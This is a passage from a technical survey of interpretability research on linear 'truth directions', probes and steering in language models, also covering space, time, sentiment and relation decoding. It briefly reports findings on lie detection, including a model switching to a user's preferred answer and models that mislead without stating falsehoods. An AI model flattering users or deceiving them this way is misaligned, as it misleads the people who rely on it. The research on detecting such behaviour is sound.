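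Probes trained on probable and improbable text did well on the plain Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. So the truth probes can't be responding only to probability. They may still be responding to what people commonly believe, since Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and so can't separate truth from common belief.

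Linear probes can miss information that nonlinear probes find. For the colours of Othello discs, a probe with a hidden layer did far better than a linear one. On true and false statements, however, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that nonlinear probes did worse than logistic regression. This suggests that reading out truth doesn't require a nonlinear probe, though the most accurate readout may still use more than one direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a full linear probe with a single axis taken from pairs of true and false statements, and finds that the full probe's advantage grows with the share of facts that the model can't produce.

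### Making a model treat false statements as true

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark again asked it to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE", this time about Spanish words. They added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. With $D$ for the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, they measured the effect on false statements as

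$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the edited false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The same scale applies to the reverse change, from true to false. The table gives some of the results, and its first column lists each probe's training data.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
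|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

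A direction calculated from statements about cities changes how the model judges Spanish vocabulary. Among the directions trained on true and false statements, those found by the mass-mean method had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although all three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

The comparison is not quite even, because the edits differed in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same probe output as the average true statement. The mass-mean edit is therefore all of $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, while an edit along any other direction is only the component of $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ in that direction. In the two-dimensional example, the lengths are 2 for the mass-mean edit and 1.41 for the other. Some of the advantage of mass-mean directions may come from their longer edits.

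The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A direction for probable text had a large effect, even though its probe classified many true and false statements badly. Marks and Tegmark don't have a full explanation, but they point to the strong correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish statements. The interventions show that the model uses these directions, but the evidence that the directions represent truth rather than probability comes mainly from the transfer tests. Interventions on negated statements would have tested this distinction better.

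### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had already tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful by changing its activations as it generated text. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder, designed to elicit common misconceptions.

The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and fit a linear probe to the output of every attention head at the last token.
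2. Select the $K$ heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out examples. The best was 83.3% accurate, while many were no better than chance.
3. While the model writes an answer, add $\alpha \sigma \theta$ to the output of each selected head at every token. Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

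Li and colleagues used 48 heads and a strength of 15 in their main comparison. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, since a model could always be truthful by answering "I have no comment". They used two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to judge the answers.

| Model | Truthful × informative, before | After | Truthful, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
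| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% | 31.6% | 49.1% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 88.6% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The LLaMA-7B row uses directions from only 5% of the questions. For this model, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, better than the intervention, and combining the two scored 51.4%.

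Li and colleagues also compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each. The mass-mean direction scored 42.3%, the linear probe's weights 34.8%, contrast-consistent search 33.4% and a random direction 31.2%. So the mass-mean direction's advantage over the probe's weights doesn't depend only on the size of the edit.

The improvement was much smaller when the model had to rank given answers instead of writing its own. LLaMA-7B ranked a true answer first on 25.9% of questions, up from 25.7%. The same directions helped a little on three other sets of questions, for example raising the score on real Google queries from 46.6% to 51.3%. Individual answers sometimes got worse. Before the intervention, the model wrote that a rabbit's foot "is supposed to bring good luck", and afterwards that it is a good luck charm. The method therefore makes truthful answers more common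 but doesn't reliably correct any particular one, and Li and colleagues considered it far from sufficient by itself.

### Where a truth direction could come from

Next-token training doesn't require a model to label statements as true or false. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that the training text comes from groups of truthful and untruthful authors, and that each group's writing has features in common. A model can predict the text better if it infers which kind of author wrote it. As evidence, Joshi and colleagues found that a probe can predict whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model generates it, and that training on some facts makes a model more truthful on other topics.

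*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a truth direction can arise even when true and false statements don't differ in style. The paper assumes only that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then predict that the next is probably false too.

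Their evidence for this assumption is limited. In a collection of annotated news articles, two mentions of events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this kind record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly denies two rumours would also contain two events labelled "certainly false".

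Ravfogel and colleagues built a small artificial language in which every text has the form $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, for example "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict $y'$ better if it checks whether $y$ was correct. As the number of attributes grows, the benefit approaches the entropy of $\rho$, which is one bit per text if half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

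The simplest model they studied has one attention layer, which averages contributions from all the tokens so far, followed by layer normalisation, which rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length. Each subject and attribute has its own perpendicular input and output vectors. The model then checks a statement as follows:

1. The subject "France" adds the output vector for "Paris", which raises the score of "Paris", and subtracts the input vector for "France".
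2. The attribute "Paris" does the reverse. It adds the input vector for "France" and subtracts the output vector for "Paris".
3. If the statement is true, these contributions cancel. If it is "France, Rome", they involve different vectors and all four remain, which makes the total longer.
4. Layer normalisation divides by the length. Any part of the vector that is the same for all statements therefore ends up larger after a true statement than after a false one, and its direction becomes a truth direction.
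5. The score of the correct next attribute also becomes larger relative to the others after a true statement, so the model predicts it more confidently.

If all the contributions have strength 1, the vector at $y$ has length $\sqrt{2}$ for a true statement and $\sqrt{3}$ for a false one. One of its fixed parts, the vector that marks the position in the text, has length 1. After normalisation, this part has length 0.71 if the statement is true and 0.58 if it is false, so a threshold of 0.64 separates all true statements from all false ones.

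Before normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true statements from the false ones, because each activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute. The activations for the true statements "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for the false statements "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so no weighted sum can be above a threshold for both true statements and below it for both false ones. The same obstacle prevented linear probes from telling black pieces from white ones in Othello-GPT, but here the network's own normalisation, which is nonlinear, removes it.

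Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of such a network, with 512 subjects and 99% true texts. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear truth direction appeared only after about 7,500, around when the network became less confident after false statements. No direction appeared when every text was true. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases.

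In this setting, a statement is "true" if it gives its subject the attribute that usually appears with that subject in the training text. A misconception that is common enough there would therefore count as true.

Results from larger models support the hypothesis about context better than they support the proposed mechanism. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations tended to raise it again. The persona hypothesis would also predict these results, so they don't favour either account. In training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, memorisation again rose quickly and the truth signal more slowly, although the two phases overlapped. But Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that layer normalisation creates the truth direction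 in that model. The signal became clearer gradually over many layers, and they expect other mechanisms contribute to it.

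## How far truth directions generalise

Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred between topics, but mostly on short, simple statements, and they did best when the training data included negations. If a model has one general truth direction, a probe trained on one kind of statement should also work on statements that have a different structure or are harder to check.

### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on labelled statements about five topics, such as animals and inventions, and found that the probes worked fairly well on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with LLaMA-30B and then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

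| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, after training on plain statements about other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on all the plain statements and negated ones about the other topic in this table | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The probes had hidden layers, so their failure wasn't due to a lack of flexibility. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

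They expect more examples of negation to help, but not to rule out properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and for those statements such properties nearly always coincide with truth.

### A direction that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $a$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

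$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau a\, t_P.$$

Suppose $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. If we train a mass-mean probe on only the two affirmative statements below, the true mean minus the false mean is $(2, 4)$, so the probe's direction is $(1, 2)$. If we train it on all four statements, the polarity-sensitive parts cancel and its direction is $(1, 0)$.

| Statement | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on all four |
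|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong, because the polarity-sensitive direction is the stronger of the two here.

The polarity-sensitive part behaves like the association between names that Marks and Tegmark suggested, because $\tau a$ is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A model could retrieve this association first and apply the negation later.

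The layer-by-layer results in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fit this explanation. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements. But at layers 4 to 10 they separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly with the labels reversed, and they got both kinds right only from the middle layers onward. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how models represent truth.

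This doesn't fully account for the results of Levinstein and Herrmann, who probed the last layers of their model, where the negation should already have taken effect. Adding negated statements to the training data should also have helped more than it did. One possible reason is that the training data for the probes tested on negated facts contained about 16,000 plain statements and only 550 negated ones, so the probes could do well in training while mostly ignoring negation.

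### Unsupervised methods find what is prominent

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, on plain statements paired with their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers they report, the probe had learned to detect negation. Its average output was 0.97 or higher for plain statements and below 0.04 for negated ones.

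Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this, but the probe in the reported results had a hidden layer. A linear probe could not have separated the groups so completely, because the subtraction gives both groups an average activation of zero and therefore the same average score before the sigmoid. The other versions tested did about as badly, but a linear one would have had to rely on something other than negation.

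Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For any yes/no property $h(q)$ of the questions, consider a probe that outputs $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so they also ran experiments.

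In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processed film reviews, each presented once with the label "positive" and once with the label "negative". The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts in each pair. The unsupervised methods had classified the original reviews well, but scored about 50% on the altered ones. Principal component analysis and a clustering method separated the reviews by the added word instead, and so did contrast-consistent search from many of its 50 random starting points.

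A direction that detected only "Banana" would not have a low loss, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get the same probability. A low loss requires a direction that separates texts combining "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed" from texts with the other two combinations. The model's activations contain even this pointless combination, which strengthens the criticism because it suggests that very many other features could also satisfy the loss.

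A more realistic experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have checked whether the word in her opinion matched the label. In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics correctly. The other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

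Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The problem is picking out the truth direction when other directions are more prominent.

Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, suggested in 2022 that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model trained on internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Labels would rule out some candidates, such as Alice, who is wrong about companies, but not a character who agrees with us on every question we can check.

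### Statements that take calculation to check

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to judge a statement. Their factual tasks ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many cities in a list are in a certain country. Their arithmetic tasks had one, two or three operations, as in "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one.

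Probes for simple facts, negated facts and two facts joined by "and" were nearly perfect and transferred well to one another. Lists of two cities were also easy, perhaps because the model can check each city separately. Performance dropped at three cities and hardly changed for longer lists. On lists of five, a probe trained on the task reached 0.82, while one trained on lists of two reached 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation worked well on that task but much less well on two operations, and probes trained on two scored below 0.65 on three. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in activations for simple facts, 1.1% for lists of five cities and 0.5% for three-step arithmetic.

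The study did not check whether the models could judge these statements correctly. If a small model can't work out a three-step sum by the end of the sentence, its activations there can't encode whether the statement is true, along any direction. The five-city lists are better evidence against a single direction, because the activations contained some information about which statements were true, but the probe trained on two-city lists did not detect it. The harder statements were also longer, which could affect transfer, and all four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

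Adding instructions to the prompt also changed the directions. One version put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" at the end. For the simple factual tasks, the directions from this version were almost perpendicular to those found without instructions. Yet the instructions improved some transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without instructions, but reached 0.96 with them.

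When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions were again close to the originals. The change therefore seems to depend at least as much on where they probed as on the request to judge the statement. Marks and Tegmark found that activations just before the answer encode the word "true" or "false", so a probe after "Answer:" may be detecting the model's upcoming reply.

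### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. A statement could be true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fictional world, or as a judgement of whether behaviour is ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

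The same probes scored about 0.55 on two new sets of lies. In one, the model answered a science question, then switched to the answer preferred by a user who claimed to have a PhD. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. The second failure is weak evidence about truth directions, because a probe that correctly identified true statements would get these labels wrong. The first matters more for lie detection, but the model may have changed its assessment of the answer because of the user's claimed expertise, instead of lying about it.

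A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside more specific ones, and that a probe that transfers poorly has just missed the general one. But a probe can also do well on every set by adding specific directions together. If a model represents true facts along $(1, 0)$ and honest replies to users along $(0, 1)$, a probe along $(1, 1)$ detects both, even though the model has no shared feature for them.

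They also consider this possibility, and their interventions are consistent with it. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction as it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, changing the odds by about 5% and 7%.

The study also shows why the angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they transfer. The activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, and differences in the other dimensions hardly affect a probe's output. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine similarity between probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

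$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on that data, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's must also do well. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to conclude that a model represents truth in unrelated ways just because the directions are nearly perpendicular.

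Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without stating anything false.

### Neither true nor false

A probe with a single direction scores every statement on a scale from false to true, including statements about things that were not in the model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category, "neither", for statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

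Ordinary true/false probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even with a procedure that let them abstain. The researchers instead combined three probes, trained to separate true statements, false statements and statements that are neither from all the others. Their method uses every token in a sentence and learns which ones matter, and it transferred to other topics better than the alternatives.

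The cosine similarity between the "true" and "false" directions was higher than the value of about −1 expected if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. The directions' effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, averaged 1.93 for the new probes and 1.73 for a more standard classifier. It would be 1 for a single axis and can be at most 2 for two directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

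However, the way they trained the probes could produce this result even if a model had a single truth axis. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 3 if the names in the statement are familiar and 0 if they are invented. True statements are then at $(1, 3)$, false ones at $(-1, 3)$ and invented ones at $(0, 0)$. With equal numbers of each, the average true statement differs from the average of the rest by $(1.5, 1.5)$, and the average false statement differs from the rest by $(-1.5, 1.5)$. These directions are perpendicular, although truth and falsehood are opposites along the first coordinate, because the probes for "true" and "false" both partly detect familiar names. Real statements about disputed or little-known facts would be a better test, and the paper says that its invented examples need further validation.

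They also steered the models just before the last part of a statement, such as after "The city of Riga is in", and compared the effect on the correct continuation with the effect on a random one. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for the new "true" direction, 0.41 for the method of Bürger and colleagues and 0.16 for mass-mean probes. These figures don't include the sign of the effect, so by themselves they don't show that the correct continuation became more likely.

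### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for directions using the model's answers instead of labelled activations. They told models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements and used gradient descent to find several perpendicular directions at once. Each direction had to make the model answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when removed, with little effect on unrelated instructions. All combinations of these directions with non-negative weights form a cone.

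To test a cone, they drew 64 random directions from it and measured how often each changed a truthful answer into an untruthful one. The table gives the average percentage for cones with different numbers of dimensions.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
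| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models have at least five perpendicular directions that change their answers almost every time. But these directions may have nothing to do with truth. A direction that made the model say "Yes" would pass the same test, since adding it would produce "Yes" and removing it would produce "No". Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish the two, because adding a truth direction should then produce "No", while adding a "Yes" direction would still produce "Yes".

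Yu and colleagues also found that all but one of the directions in each cone were perpendicular to the usual mass-mean direction, and took this as a sign that truth has additional structure. The cosine similarities were around a billionth. Random directions in Gemma-2-9B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the search procedure probably forced these directions to be perpendicular.

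### When a direction would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that whether a language model has beliefs is an empirical question. Some critics rule beliefs out because models only predict which words follow which, but Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true could help a model do this. They don't think an accurate probe would settle the question, though. In their example, someone makes accurate stock forecasts by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, because he invests according to his own tips.

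They take three conditions from a 2023 paper by Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. In a separate 2024 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use.

Truth directions are accurate for simple facts. However, a probe that measures a model's beliefs should be wrong wherever the model has learned something false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make a related criticism of training probes on human labels, which assumes that the model has learned the same facts we have.

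Coherence means that judgements fit together logically. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions handled negation and "and" well. But a probe can give a statement and its negation coherent probabilities without tracking truth, as the proof about contrast-consistent search showed. That method's outputs also aren't degrees of belief, because more extreme probabilities lower its loss however uncertain the model is. Changing 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, for example, lowers the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001.

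Uniformity has the weakest support of the conditions, given the failures on counting and arithmetic. The best evidence for use still comes from Marks and Tegmark, whose direction from statements about cities changed how a model judged Spanish vocabulary. Ying and colleagues' general direction covered far more kinds of statement, but steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers. No direction in these studies has yet met both conditions, so calling any of them a "belief" seems premature, though several carry information about which simple statements are true.

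## Directions for places, dates, sentiment and relations

Most of the probes described so far read properties with two or three values, such as whether a statement is true or which player owns a disc. Places and dates vary continuously, so a probe for them must do more than separate groups. If a model has a "north" direction, the projection of a place's representation onto it should rise steadily with latitude.

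### Maps and calendars

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such directions in the LLaMA-2 models. They collected about 40,000 names of places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. For dates, they used 38,000 historical figures with their years of death, 31,000 songs, films and books, and 28,000 newspaper headlines. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict its coordinates or date. With the activations as the rows of $A$ and the true values as the rows of $Y$, the probe's weights minimise

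$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2,$$

where the second term penalises large weights and so makes it harder to memorise the training examples.

The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model on names that were not used to train the probes. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
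| World | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer of 256 units, did hardly better than the linear ones and sometimes worse. By contrast, adding a hidden layer greatly improved probes for the colours of Othello discs. Probes scored higher on larger models, and scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers before levelling off. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference.

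A good score doesn't show that the model has a map, though. Suppose it only stores which country a place is in, with $x_c = 1$ for places in country $c$ and 0 for all others. A linear probe can then compute

$$\text{latitude} \approx \sum_c \text{lat}_c\, x_c,$$

which puts every place at the latitude of its country's centre. The geography would be in the probe's weights, which it learned from the labels.

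To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probes. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random predictions would score 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in the missing country. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction on the map but at the wrong positions. Features for individual countries couldn't produce this result, because the probe would have no weight for the missing country, but broader features such as the continent could. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore call the result weak evidence. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error was 0.433, close to chance.

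The results were much better for dates than for places. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, so the case for a continuous direction seems stronger for time than for space.

Gurnee and Tegmark also point out that a probe may decode a map that the model doesn't use. They searched for individual neurons whose weights point along the probe directions, and found some whose activity tracks location or date. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade the model predicted after "was written in 19" for a song, a film and a book. When they switched off a "space neuron", the model's loss on the word "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" rose by 1.97, which made the word about seven times less likely. But this example comes from a list of the ten contexts where the loss rose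 most, so it doesn't show how much the neuron matters in ordinary text. The experiments also changed single neurons rather than the projection onto the probe's directions, so the evidence for the maps comes mainly from decoding.

### Sentiment

The interventions are much more thorough for sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways:

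- the difference between the average activations at positive and negative adjectives
- the weights of a logistic regression
- the direction along which the activations vary most
- the line between two clusters found without labels
- a direction trained so that swapping the projection onto it between two reviews changes the model's answer.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction. Some agreement is expected because all five methods used the same adjectives. The clustering direction's generalization is more impressive. It came from only 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, but it also picked out positive and negative words in ordinary web text and in a French translation of *Harry Potter*. A word's projection also depends on context. In "You never fail", the projection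 of "fail" is negative in the early layers and becomes positive a few layers later.

The directions differed in how well they worked for interventions. Tigges and colleagues tested them in Pythia-1.4B by swapping the projections onto each direction between positive and negative phrases from real film reviews. The trained direction reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases, the other four in 12% to 17%, and a random one in 0.6%. Training a plane or a three-dimensional space rather than a direction gave worse results on these reviews.

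Tigges and colleagues then removed the trained direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B. On reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would score 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The model still scored 12 points above chance, which suggests that other directions also carry some sentiment or that the method found the main direction imperfectly. They suspect that the direction might also split into several more specific ones.

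### What commas store

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but attention heads can collect the sentiment of the preceding phrase at a comma, and later heads can read it there instead of going back to each word. Replacing the whole activation at every comma with an average one lowered accuracy by 19 points, so for this task the sentiment direction accounts for nearly all the useful information at the commas.

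A more controlled test used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model must predict how one of them feels about an invitation. The researchers replaced activations with those from a story with the opposite preference, and kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't get the information from elsewhere. Replacing the activations at the words before the comma reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and replacing only those at the commas reduced it by 37%.

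The model relied more on punctuation when the answer came later. The full stop had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase before it when the rest of the story immediately followed the preference, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens separated them. These summaries fit other results on where to probe. Marks and Tegmark found information about a statement's truth at its final full stop, and Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of headlines better by probing a full stop added at the end.

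### Relations as affine maps

A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" connects a subject to one of many possible objects. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one map could take every musician to the right instrument, or every country to its capital. Let $s$ be the activation at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and $o$ the activation from which the model predicts the object. The layers in between compute $o = F(s)$, a complicated nonlinear function that also depends on the prompt. Near one example $s_0$, a standard approximation is

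$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}.$$

The matrix $W$, called the Jacobian, records how much each entry of the output changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight examples of a relation $r$. Because the averages underestimated the size of the changes, they also multiplied $W$ by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1. The result is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant vector:

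$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of the token "trumpet", the score of "trumpet" is approximately $u_t \cdot (\beta W_r s + b_r)$, leaving out the final normalisation. This equals $(\beta W_r^\top u_t) \cdot s$ plus a constant. So if the linear map works, "plays the trumpet" has a fixed direction, $\beta W_r^\top u_t$, in the model's activations for musicians, and playing any other instrument has one too.

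Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts that the model predicted correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same next token as the full model for most subjects. Adding a constant vector without multiplying by a matrix, as in "king − man + woman", worked much less well. Linear methods failed on some relations. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched those predictions more than 6% of the time.

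They also used the map to edit subjects. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output $o'$ for a guitarist and changed the subject's activation by

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o),$$

with an approximate inverse that ignores the directions in which $W_r$ has little effect. The relations with accurate maps were mostly those where such edits worked, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two scores. The evidence is therefore both decoding and intervention. It is somewhat generous to the linear account, because the researchers chose the best layer for each relation and checked only the first token of each answer.

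The maps can also recover facts when a prompt is misleading. When a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeats the error. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while applying the relation's map to the last mention of the subject ranked it first 54% of the time.

This method seems to work especially well for grammar. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) report 90% agreement with the model on relations between forms of a word. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) trains the affine map instead of computing it by averaging Jacobians.

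### Frequency in the training data

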